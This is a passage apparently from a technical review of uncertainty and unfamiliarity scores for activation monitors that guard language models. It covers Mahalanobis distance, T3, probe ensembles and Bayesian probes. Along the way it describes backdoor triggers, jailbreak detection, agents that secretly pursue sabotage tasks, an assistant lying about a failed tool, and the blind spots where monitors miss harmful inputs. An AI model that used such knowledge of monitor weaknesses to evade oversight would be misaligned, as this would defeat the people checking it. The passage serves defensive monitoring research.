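All these scores need one vector per input, so the developer must choose a layer and a way to combine the token vectors. Averaging is common but can hide what makes an input unusual. Hofmann and colleagues give a toy example in which every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups.

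AP-OOD builds on Mahalanobis distance, whose square is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions. For each direction, it replaces the plain average over tokens with a weighted one that emphasises the tokens pointing most strongly in that direction, and it learns the directions from familiar data. With equal token weights and as many directions as dimensions, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance. On CNN articles, the hardest of the four sets, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.97. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar articles, the share of CNN articles that went undetected fell from 92% to 13%.

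A density score computed from the text itself has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues trained a language model on safe conversations and used its average perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token, as an unfamiliarity score. The score worked well on extreme flattery, where many words are unusual, but badly when an assistant lied about a failed software tool, because only a few tokens were odd.

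The last token can be a better choice than an average if training has taught the model to gather the relevant information there. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned language models to classify conversations as safe or unsafe from the last token. They then added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the classifier's score and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. They tested this on familiar harmful conversations and on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from training. Averaged over all eight sets, the classifier alone caught 38.8% of cases (31.3% on the seven new kinds). Adding distances from the classifier's own last-token activations raised the average to 44.8% (38.1% on the new kinds). Averaging over tokens instead gave only 39.3% overall, and using activations from the original model gave at most 40.0%. The result may not carry over to ordinary probes, which leave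 the base model unchanged. The last token did worst in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison of such probes.

There is also no standard layer to monitor. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) monitors all layers, because the signal from backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2. *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks, instead selects eight layers using a separate set of known jailbreaks. This may favour layers that reveal known attacks over layers that would reveal new ones.

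### Too few examples for the covariance

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If a monitor has 500 training examples, their deviations from the mean span at most 499 directions. The estimated variance is zero in at least 3,597 other directions, so the matrix is singular (it has no inverse) and the formula for D cannot be computed.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simple matrix that has equal variance in every direction:

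C_α = (1 − α)C + ατI

Here τ is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data. Every direction now has a variance of at least ατ, so the inverse exists. But in those 3,597 directions, the variance comes entirely from α and τ, and the data contain no evidence about its correct value. If τ is 1, a deviation of 1 in such a direction adds 10 to D² when α is 0.1, and 100 when α is 0.01.

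Another option is to ignore correlations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* takes the change in the last token's activation from one layer to the next, standardises each entry separately and measures the length of the resulting vector. This needs only 4,096 variances per layer for Llama-3-8B, but it would give (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same score in the correlated example above.

*TrajGuard* keeps only the leading principal components before applying shrinkage. This makes the covariance much easier to estimate, but it discards directions in which familiar data vary little. According to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, misbehaviour shows most clearly in low-variance entries, so the discarded directions may be the most useful.

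The problem remains even when there are more examples than dimensions. With 8,192 Gaussian training examples in 4,096 dimensions, new familiar inputs have about twice the average squared distance of the training examples, because the estimated covariance fits random variation in the training sample. A threshold set on the training examples would flag far too many familiar inputs, so developers should set it on examples held out of the fit.

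Adding a few examples can also change the covariance greatly. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the training data. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to calculate the distance score, that version flagged 7.6%, and its average detection of misbehaviour stayed at 44.8%.

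A simple calculation shows how so few examples can have this effect. Suppose 10,000 examples have variance 1 in some direction, and we add 20 that lie 100 units away. The variance rises to about 21, and the new group's distance, measured in standard deviations, falls from 100 to about 22. This correction makes everything else in that direction look more familiar too, presumably including harmful requests in Swahili. Feng and colleagues tested only harmless Swahili requests.

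### High density is not the same as being typical

By Mahalanobis distance, the training mean is the most familiar point, but in many dimensions real examples almost never lie near it. In a Gaussian with 1,024 independent dimensions, each with variance 1, a sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,024 terms that average 1, so samples lie about √1,024 = 32 from the centre. Over 99% of them are between 30 and 34 from it. The density at the centre is about 10²²² times higher than at radius 32, but the region near the centre has so little volume that almost no samples fall there.

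A biased coin behaves the same way. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But a typical sequence has about 600 heads, so 1,000 heads in a row would be good reason to suspect a different coin. The typical set is the set of outcomes with roughly the usual density, and an outcome can fall outside it by being either too probable or too improbable.

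An activation monitor could encounter this with long prompts. An average over many tokens usually varies less than an average over a few, so if a developer fits the Gaussian to averaged activations from short prompts, long prompts may land unusually close to the mean and look very familiar. A score based on the gap between D and its normal value would flag these prompts, while D alone would not.

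Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Trust The Typical* that harmful text can lie too close to the centre. They measured Mahalanobis distance from a large set of safe prompts, using vectors from a text encoder (a model that turns a text into a single vector). AUROC was between 0.22 and 0.27 on four of six collections of attacks and other harmful prompts. These values are far below 0.5, so the harmful prompts were generally closer to the mean than the safe ones were, perhaps because the harmful prompts are short and uniform while the safe ones are very varied.

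### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues' method, T3, learns what safe prompts look like, without needing harmful examples, and flags anything atypical. It runs each prompt through three text encoders and does not use the guarded model's activations, so it is not an activation monitor. The same calculations would work on activations, but T3's results do not show how well.

For each encoder, T3 compares a new prompt with a reference set of safe prompts. Around every reference prompt, it draws a ball that just reaches that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Around every new prompt, it draws a ball that reaches the k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. It then computes four features:

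- Precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density counts how many reference balls contain the new prompt, divided by a constant.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that fall inside the new prompt's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference prompt falls inside the new prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.

Three encoders give twelve numbers per prompt. T3 fits a model to the numbers from safe prompts. The model is either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single group of data. A new prompt gets a high score if its numbers are improbable under that model. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, T3 can treat a prompt as atypical in any direction, including when it has too many safe neighbours.

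Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to about 40,000 safe prompts from general instruction collections. The table compares the published FPR at 95% detection for the support vector version with the best other system on each of six benchmarks. The first three contain toxic or hateful posts and comments, and the others contain harmful requests:

| Benchmark | T3 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
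| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% (LlamaGuard) |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

The paper's headline comparison for OffensEval is 2.0% against 75.2% for DuoGuard. DuoGuard is weaker on that benchmark than Perspective API or PolyGuard, but the gap is still very large.

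The meaning of the percentages is less clear. Ganguly and colleagues define them as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. Their figures suggest that they calculated the reverse, the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold is set to pass 95% of safe ones. For example, one test with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks has a published rate of 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. On this reading, T3's 2% on OffensEval is the share of offensive texts it missed while flagging 5% of safe prompts, not its false alarm rate. That would still be an excellent result.

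Recall and coverage are difficult to use in practice because they depend on which other prompts are in the test batch. A benchmark may contain thousands of similar harmful prompts, so each prompt's ball is small and contains few safe prompts. In live traffic, a harmful request may have only unrelated harmless requests around it, so its ball would be larger and more likely to contain safe prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues used only precision and density, which do not depend on the batch, the published rate rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks.

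The choice of encoder also matters. With larger encoders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, T3's rate on OffensEval was between 28% and 41%. These figures seem to contradict Ganguly and colleagues' description of the method as robust to the choice of encoder.

### Harm or a different source?

T3's main benchmarks have a flaw similar to the one in Wang and colleagues' probe training data. The safe prompts come from instruction collections, while the harmful texts come from other sources, which in OffensEval means social media posts. A detector that only recognised social media posts would do very well on OffensEval. Testing T3 on harmless posts from the same source would show whether it does this, but the benchmarks include none.

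T3's success across 14 languages is ambiguous for the same reason. Ganguly and colleagues describe the safe training text as English, and Feng and colleagues' Swahili result shows that a distance score can easily flag text as a threat just because its language is new. But language cannot be the whole explanation, because T3 did equally well on the harmful prompts in English.

Tests that draw both classes from one source are more informative. Ganguly and colleagues ran one on HH-RLHF, a set of paired replies in which people marked the reply they preferred. They treated preferred replies as safe and rejected ones as harmful. Every method they tested had an AUROC of about 0.5. This test is probably too hard, because a rejected reply may just be less helpful, and some preferred replies contain long lists of profanities. They conclude that T3 depends on a carefully chosen set of safe examples.

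Their best reply to the objection is OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests that sound alarming. It supplies both harmless and toxic prompts. The researchers refitted T3 to 3,500 of the harmless prompts and tested it on 1,500 others and 600 toxic ones:

| System | AUROC | Published FPR at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| T3, Gaussian mixture | 0.91 | 22.2% |
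| T3, support vector machine | 0.93 | 25.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.89 | 14.8% |
| DuoGuard | 0.93 | 43.5% |
| Mixture of Gaussians fitted directly to text vectors | 0.75 | 68.8% |

T3 does more than recognise a prompt's source, since it separates harmful from harmless prompts here and does much better than a simple density model. But its rate is about ten times higher than on OffensEval, and its advantage over the best safety classifiers mostly disappears. It also had the benefit of being fitted to the benchmark's own harmless prompts, unlike the ready-made classifiers. The published rates are again multiples of 1/600, and there are 600 toxic prompts, so the rates are probably the share of toxic prompts missed when 5% of harmless prompts are wrongly refused.

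T3 was not refit in this way for XSTest, another set of prompts that tests over-refusal. Its two versions had published rates of 81% and 88% there, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.58. A model of ordinary safe instructions is evidently little help in spotting harmful requests that are short and plainly worded. Some harmful inputs look familiar, so better estimates of distance or density would not help detect them.

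The same paper also tested relative Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 0.65 on OffensEval. This result is weak evidence about the method in general, because the researchers fitted one Gaussian to a random subset of the safe data and the background Gaussian to the full set. The two Gaussians were therefore nearly the same, so subtracting one distance from the other removed most of the signal.

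### Unanswerable questions and hallucinations

Researchers have also used geometric scores to predict whether the base model will answer correctly. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, tested whether unanswerable questions lie far from answerable ones. Du wrote matched pairs that differ in one element, such as "What is the next prime number after 29?" and the same question about "the largest prime number", which does not exist. The score was the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) from the average activation of answerable questions of the same type. Du tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

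| Type of question | Pairs | AUROC over three models | Significant difference in distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.78–0.84 | In all three |
| Python code | 30 | 0.77–0.82 | In Qwen only |
| Facts | 10 | 0.66–0.71 | In none |

The factual pairs included the capital of France and the capital of France in 2050. Du argues that such questions have an ordinary form, whereas an undefined quantity disrupts the structure of a mathematical question. This is plausible, but a test with ten pairs could easily miss a moderate effect. The AUROCs are also probably a little too high, because each answerable question helped define the average from which Du measured its distance. Only the significance tests correct for this, which may be why the factual AUROCs look better than chance.

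The mathematical signal was strongest in layers 2 to 5 and weaker near the output. Du acknowledges that the unanswerable questions may contain unusual wording, and the early peak is consistent with that explanation. Question type affected the activations more than answerability did. A monitor whose reference set lacks code, for example, may therefore treat all code as unfamiliar, whatever its content.

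Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* and treat false answers as an OOD problem. A language model chooses each token much as a classifier chooses a class, with one weight vector for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues adapted two scores from image classification. The first measures how closely the final activation aligns with the weight vector of the top-scoring token. The second measures how far the activation would have to move before another token won. For the winning token a and an alternative c, that distance is approximately

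|(w_a − w_c)·z + b_a − b_c| / ‖w_a − w_c‖

where z is the activation, and w and b are the tokens' weights and constants. The method averages this over likely alternatives, scales it by the activation's distance from a central point and averages again over the whole answer. Low values suggest a hallucination.

On three reasoning benchmarks and two models, the scores had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. The scores add little delay and need only one answer per question. Liu and colleagues note that their advantage over perplexity can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

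Despite the name, neither score measures distance from training data. The original methods used the mean of the training activations as their central point, but a language model's training set is too large to average over and often isn't public. Liu and colleagues replaced the mean with the point at which the model gives every token equal probability. For the Llama model they tested, that point is zero, and it worked better than a mean estimated from the benchmark's training questions. The resulting score depends on how decisively the base model picks its next token. It would give an activation monitor some information about the base model's confidence, but none about whether the monitor's own training set covers the input.

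## When does disagreement within an ensemble reveal an unfamiliar input?

An ensemble is a group of predictors trained for the same task. Its members should agree where the training data determine the answer but may differ elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as an unfamiliarity score. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that this score does not compare the input with the training inputs. It therefore reveals an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond to it differently.

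The linear probe in the earlier example had weights (1.5, 0) and gave the input at (2, 40) the same score as a typical harmful example. Suppose we train two such probes on slightly different samples and get weights of (1.5, 0.1) and (1.5, −0.1):

| Input | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a typical harmful example | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (2, 40) | 0.999 | 0.27 |
| (6, 0) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

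The difference in the second weight has no effect on the typical example, but it makes the two probes disagree strongly at (2, 40), which reveals that this input is unfamiliar. Disagreement doesn't reveal the unfamiliar input at (6, 0), because both probes extrapolate in the same way there.

### Two scores for disagreement

Mutual information, the epistemic term in the entropy decomposition, is the most common score. The main alternative is the variance of the verdict scores:

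V = (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

It comes from a similar decomposition, which Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, give for any number of classes. With two classes it reduces to

p̄(1 − p̄) = V + (1/M) Σ p_m(1 − p_m)

The last term is the average uncertainty of the individual members. At (2, 40), the two probes have a variance of 0.13, out of a maximum of 0.25, and a mutual information of 0.36 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69.

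When members nearly agree, mutual information is approximately V / (2p̄(1 − p̄)), where V is the variance of their scores and p̄ is the mean, so it is more sensitive than variance to differences near 0 and 1. Scores of 0.01 and 0.03 have the same variance as scores of 0.49 and 0.51, but about 13 times the mutual information. This matters for monitors because most traffic is harmless, so most verdict scores should be close to 0. In tests on image classifiers, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs more reliably than two other measures of epistemic uncertainty, though the ranking may depend on the kind of shift.

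Both scores can miss differences that the sigmoid flattens. If w·h + b is 6 for one probe and 12 for another, their verdict scores are 0.998 and 0.99999. A developer can avoid this by measuring the spread of w·h + b itself.

### What can vary, and what it costs

The best-known version is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. They trained several neural networks separately from different random starting weights and averaged the predictions. For tasks with numerical answers, each network outputs a mean and a variance. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, while the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. Deep ensembles became the standard baseline for other methods, although their advantage narrows when the individual networks are well calibrated.

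The developer of an activation monitor can also keep one base model and vary only the probes:

| What varies | What the members share | Cost of M members |
|---|---|---|
| Whole networks | Training data | M networks to train, store and run |
| The sample of training data each probe receives | Activations | M linear probes |
| The probes' starting weights | Activations and training data | M linear probes |
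| The layer each probe monitors | Training data and one base model | M linear probes, plus access to M layers |

Five linear probes on activations with 4,096 entries have about 20,000 weights in total, whereas five separate 8-billion-parameter language models have 40 billion and need five times the computation of one. Only one of those models would produce the reply that the user receives, so the activations of the other four would have played no part in it.

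### Do deep ensembles add anything to one larger network?

Deep ensembles tend to disagree more on unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), a deep ensemble's disagreement, measured by mutual information, was 3.2 times as high on OOD inputs as on familiar ones. The ratio was 3.4 for another type of ensemble that needs fewer resources. Both figures come from a single run. Mutual information was better for detecting OOD inputs, but ordinary confidence was better for detecting errors on familiar inputs, since many of those errors come from ambiguity. *probly* (2026) reports that a deep ensemble of ResNet-50 image classifiers clearly beat the single-model baseline at OOD detection.

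These results leave open whether the disagreement itself is responsible. Abe and colleagues tested this with 13 ensembles of five image classifiers. Variance was higher on unfamiliar images, but familiar and unfamiliar images had almost the same variance when the individual members were equally uncertain about them. Disagreement therefore added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty, and a single larger network could match the ensemble. The unfamiliar datasets all contained the same classes as the training data, so the result applies to covariate shift and may not hold for new classes.

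In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied regression models that compute more random features of an input than there are training examples and train only the final linear layer. An infinite ensemble of these models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared change in a member's prediction as its width grows to infinity. This variance matches a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions about the features.

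If ensembles and larger networks do much the same thing, an ensemble's members should disagree less as they grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found this in networks that classify handwritten digits. Mutual information, which measures the disagreement, was lower in wider networks on both digits and unfamiliar images of clothing, but its AUROC for telling the two apart improved slightly. Disagreement can therefore still rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones even if it shrinks overall, but an operator who switches to larger members would need a new threshold.

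Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion for language models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They split a model's avoidable prediction error into a visible part, which disappears when the members' predictions are pooled, and an invisible part, which remains because the members share it. Their fitted exponents for public model families imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by 24–37% and the invisible part by 42–53%. As models grow, disagreement therefore accounts for a larger share of the error, and ensembles become more competitive with a single larger model with the same total number of parameters. This comparison concerns how well models predict text, not how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, but the members of one model family did disagree more on specialised material such as chess games and chemical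 formulas than on ordinary web text.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models disagree less when they share more of their training before splitting. Probes on one base model are an extreme case, since they share the entire network.

### Why probes tend to agree

Training a deep network can lead to many different solutions, but a linear probe usually has only one. Regularised logistic regression minimises

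(1/N) Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one, and λ is a positive number that penalises large weights. This function is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl) and has a single lowest point. Wherever training starts, it reaches the same probe if it runs for long enough, and an ensemble of such probes is one probe stored several times.

Stopping training early or leaving out the penalty lets the ensemble members differ, but often not by much. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) trained 32 linear classifiers on the frozen features of an image network, varying only the starting weights. The average cosine similarity between the classifiers' weight vectors was about 0.96, where 1 means identical directions.

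Without a penalty, starting weights leave a lasting trace if activations have more entries than there are training examples. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives the effect for linear regression. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that the training activations span, so the random starting values survive in all the others. If those values have standard deviation α, the variance among members on a new activation h is

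α²‖h⊥‖²

where h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to every training activation. Young stresses that α is a setting of the training procedure and says nothing about how much is unknown, so the size of the disagreement is arbitrary. Its ranking of inputs is more meaningful, because α is the same for all of them and ‖h⊥‖ measures how far an input lies outside the span of the training data. But a developer can compute ‖h⊥‖ directly, without training an ensemble. A penalty on the weights removes even this signal, because it shrinks the leftover starting values to zero.

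Probes on the same layer also all miss any information that its activations leave out. If the base model gives an unfamiliar request nearly the same activation as a familiar harmless one, all the probes will score it as harmless, however different their weights are.

### Five probes and one shortcut

Resampling the training data changes the optimum itself. The developer trains each probe on N examples drawn with replacement from the original N, so each sample repeats some examples and omits about 37% of them. Disagreement between the probes shows how much they depend on particular examples, but it cannot reveal a shortcut that works on every training example.

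Suppose a training set has 50 harmful prompts, all phrased as questions, and 50 harmless ones, all phrased as commands. The first entry of each activation is 2 for a question and −2 for a command. The second responds to harmful content but is noisy, averaging 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. In every resample, sentence form separates the classes perfectly, so every probe relies mainly on the first entry. Five probes might have the weights below, with b = 0. The last column gives their scores for a harmful command at (−2, 1), a combination absent from training:

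| Probe | Weights | Score for the harmful command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 0.3) | 0.024 |
| 2 | (1.9, 0.4) | 0.032 |
| 3 | (2.1, 0.2) | 0.018 |
| 4 | (2.0, 0.4) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (1.8, 0.3) | 0.036 |

All five probes assign a high probability to the prompt being harmless, and their mutual information is only about 0.0007 nats. If just one of the 100 training prompts had been a harmful command, about 37% of resamples would have left it out, and the probes trained with it might have differed from those trained without it. Resampling can amplify evidence like this only if it is already in the training data.

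Varying the harmful examples much more widely may not help either. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each category of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probes' weight vectors. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model represents harmfulness along very few directions. The probes may also be similar because the harmless examples for every category came from Alpaca, so each probe may largely have learned to recognise Alpaca prompts.

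They then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were also highly accurate. The activations evidently contained more than one direction that separated the training data, although ordinary training had found nearly the same one for every category.

### Forcing the members apart

Developers can add a penalty that rewards differences between members. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues tried two on their linear classifiers. One makes the members' weight vectors as close to perpendicular as possible. The other gives each member a small extra layer and penalises correlations between the outputs of those layers. On one frozen image network, the AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images were:

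| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own confidence | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Disagreement, different starting weights only | 0.812 | 0.858 |
| Disagreement, perpendicular weights | 0.843 | 0.892 |
| Disagreement, uncorrelated outputs | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.934 |

The penalties clearly helped, but the best ensemble only matched the confidence of a single network, and a simple distance score beat both. Too strong a penalty hurt detection. At eight times the best strength, the AUROCs for uncorrelated outputs fell to 0.765 and 0.833. On features from a text model, the perpendicular weights still improved detection, but the second penalty lost its advantage.

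More disagreement does not guarantee better detection, even with separate networks. In another test by Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, ten small networks trained separately had about 400 times the prediction variance of ten linear classifiers with perpendicular weights. The networks' AUROC was slightly higher on near-OOD images (0.666 against 0.644) and no better on far-OOD ones (0.672 against 0.679).

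*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared 14 methods using small networks with one hidden layer, all trained on the same frozen image features. These networks have no single optimum, so different starting weights can matter more. The ensemble still ranked eleventh at detecting far-OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.93 for the best method. But it ranked first at choosing which examples to label next, so its disagreement carried useful information. Both studies mainly used images, so activation monitors could behave differently.

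### A monitor that averages six layers

Probes on different layers at least receive different activations. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI built such a monitor in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained it on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a language model believes to be false. The monitor, called LinearEnsemble, consists of six linear probes on layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. It has about 12,000 to 49,000 parameters in total, depending on the model.

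To check an AI agent for sabotage, the monitor adds a question after each action, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. It then fills in the answer "No" and, separately, "Yes". For each probe, it subtracts the score for "Yes" from the score for "No", then averages the six differences. A high average suggests that "No" would be a lie.

LinearEnsemble uses only this average and ignores disagreement between layers. If three layers give a difference of 0.8 and the other three give −0.8, the result is 0, the same as when all six give 0. In tests where agents secretly pursued a second task, LinearEnsemble had an AUROC of 0.89 on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, while two designs that process the layers jointly reached 0.98. Those designs also use many tokens where LinearEnsemble uses one, so the gap may not come from averaging over layers.

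The same six scores could provide an unfamiliarity score with almost no extra computation, but their raw spread would be a poor choice. Some layers contain better information than others, so their probes will differ even on familiar inputs, and a developer would have to compare the spread with its normal range. Because all six probes are trained on the same transcripts, a shortcut present at every layer would also make them agree on an input unlike any of those transcripts.

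## How do Bayesian probes and Gaussian processes express uncertainty?

A Bayesian probe uses a probability distribution over all possible weight vectors. An ensemble, by contrast, compares only a handful of predictors, which may agree just because training never produced one that differs. The probe's distribution starts broad, and each training example shifts probability towards the weights that fit it. If the weights that remain plausible give very different outputs for an input, the training data do not determine the output for that input, and the spread can serve as an unfamiliarity score. A Gaussian process applies the same idea to functions in general, so it does not have to assume that the output depends linearly on the activation.

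### Bayesian linear regression

The mathematics is simplest for a probe that predicts a number y, such as a severity rating. Bayesian linear regression assumes that y equals w·h plus random noise with variance r. Before training, each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance q. After training, the weights have a Gaussian posterior with covariance

S = (XᵀX / r + I / q)⁻¹

and mean SXᵀy / r. Here X holds one training activation per row, y lists the labels, and I is the identity matrix. For a new activation h, the variance of the prediction is

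hᵀSh + r

The first term comes from not knowing the weights and is epistemic, while the noise r is aleatoric.

Suppose the training set has 100 observations, all at (1, 0), and q and r are both 1. Then S has 1/101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first weight is known to within about 0.1, while the second is as uncertain as it was before training. Without the noise term, the variance is about 0.01 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). At (3, 0) it is only about 0.09, although no training example is near that point, and it doesn't reach 1 until about (10, 0).

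The probe remains confident so far out because it assumes a linear relation. Under that assumption, observations at (1, 0) determine the slope, and the slope determines the answer everywhere on the first axis. The variance doesn't account for the possibility that the relation bends beyond (1, 0).

An ordinary probe trained on these data would probably give the second entry a weight of 0, even though that entry never varied in training and the data therefore contain no evidence that it is irrelevant. The Bayesian probe also gives it a mean weight of 0, but keeps the full prior variance around that mean.

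### The Laplace approximation

A monitor usually outputs a probability, and for logistic regression the posterior has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian, in three steps:

1. Train the probe as usual. As *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains, training with a penalty on squared weights finds the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. For the penalty λ in the earlier formula for logistic regression with N examples, the prior variance is q = 1/(2Nλ).
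2. Centre a Gaussian on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the training loss, S = (Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)hᵢhᵢᵀ + I/q)⁻¹, where pᵢ is the probe's output for training example i.
3. For a new input, compute the logit w·h + b and its variance u = hᵀSh. The averaged verdict score is approximately σ((w·h + b) / √(1 + πu/8)).

A larger variance therefore pulls the score towards 0.5. Suppose the earlier probe with weights (1.5, 0) has posterior variances of 0.05 and 1 for those weights, and b is known to be 0:

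| Input | Ordinary score | Variance of the logit | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a typical harmful example | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| (6, 0) | 0.9999 | 1.8 | 0.999 |
| (2, 40) | 0.95 | 1,600 | 0.53 |

The averaged score at (2, 40) is now close to 0.5. The score at (6, 0) has barely changed, because the training data cover that direction. Along the first axis, the averaged score cannot exceed σ(10.7), or 0.99998, however far out the input lies, whereas the ordinary score tends to 1.

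*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, points out that averaging does not move the 0.5 boundary. An operator with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would therefore get the same alarms as before. With a threshold of 0.9, the input at (2, 40) would no longer raise an alarm, which an operator is unlikely to want from an uncertainty-aware monitor. The variance of the logit is more useful as a separate unfamiliarity score.

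*Factor pre-training in Bayesian multivariate logistic models* (2024) also derives the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for logistic models. This factor is 0.25 for a training example that the probe scores at 0.5, but only 0.001 for one that it scores at 0.999. If the probe separates its training data very confidently, the examples therefore hardly narrow the posterior, and the variance depends mostly on the prior.

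The approximation also gives a little protection against shortcuts. For example, the first of the five earlier probes that scored a harmful command as harmless has weights (2.0, 0.3). With a prior variance of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in the second entry, the variance of the logit is about three times as high for the harmful command as for the average harmful training prompt, but averaging only raises the command's score from 0.024 to about 0.06.

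### Is the last layer enough?

Developers often apply the Laplace approximation only to a network's last layer, because a covariance over all the weights would be enormous. A linear probe on a frozen model is already such a layer. With 4,096 weights, S has about 17 million entries. This is manageable, so the probe does not need the shortcuts used for larger models. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), for example, describes a version for LoRA adapters (small sets of trained weights added to a model) that factorises the curvature matrix into smaller pieces. It also replaces h in the variance formula with the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Developers could use the same replacement for attention probes and other nonlinear monitors.

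*Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) used a cruder approximation for a classification layer on BERT, a small language model, keeping only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. The effect on calibration was modest. This is weak evidence about the full method, since a diagonal matrix ignores any dependence between weights.

Gillis and Trappenberg list two limitations of the last-layer version. It describes the posterior with a single Gaussian and treats the network's features as certain. They also describe a variational alternative, which learns the posterior during training and gives the predictive distribution in one pass without sampling.

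Researchers disagree about how much the second limitation matters. Some argue that the last layer misses uncertainty from earlier layers. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared last-layer models with models that treat every weight in a linearised network as uncertain, and found that the two did about equally well across regression, image and text tasks. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the last-layer version took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and used 21 GB of memory instead of 71. In a theoretical analysis of randomly initialised networks, they found that the full version has an advantage in one case, when training examples far outnumber the network's width. That advantage disappeared in their experiments once they trained the networks.

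The objection is weaker for an activation monitor anyway, because the activations come from the deployed base model, whose weights are known. But, as with an ensemble of probes on one layer, the posterior cannot recover information that is missing from the layer's activations.

### Kernels and distance

A Gaussian process describes uncertainty about a function directly. Its kernel k(h, h′) gives the covariance between the function's values at two activations, and so determines how much an observation at one point reveals about another. With noise of variance r, the variance at h after training is

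k(h, h) − kᵀ(K + rI)⁻¹k

The vector k contains the kernel values between h and each training activation, and the matrix K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training activations. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the amount by which the training data reduce it.

If the kernel is q times the inner product of h and h′, the Gaussian process is exactly the Bayesian linear regression above, as Wilson and colleagues explain. The most common alternative, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, depends only on distance:

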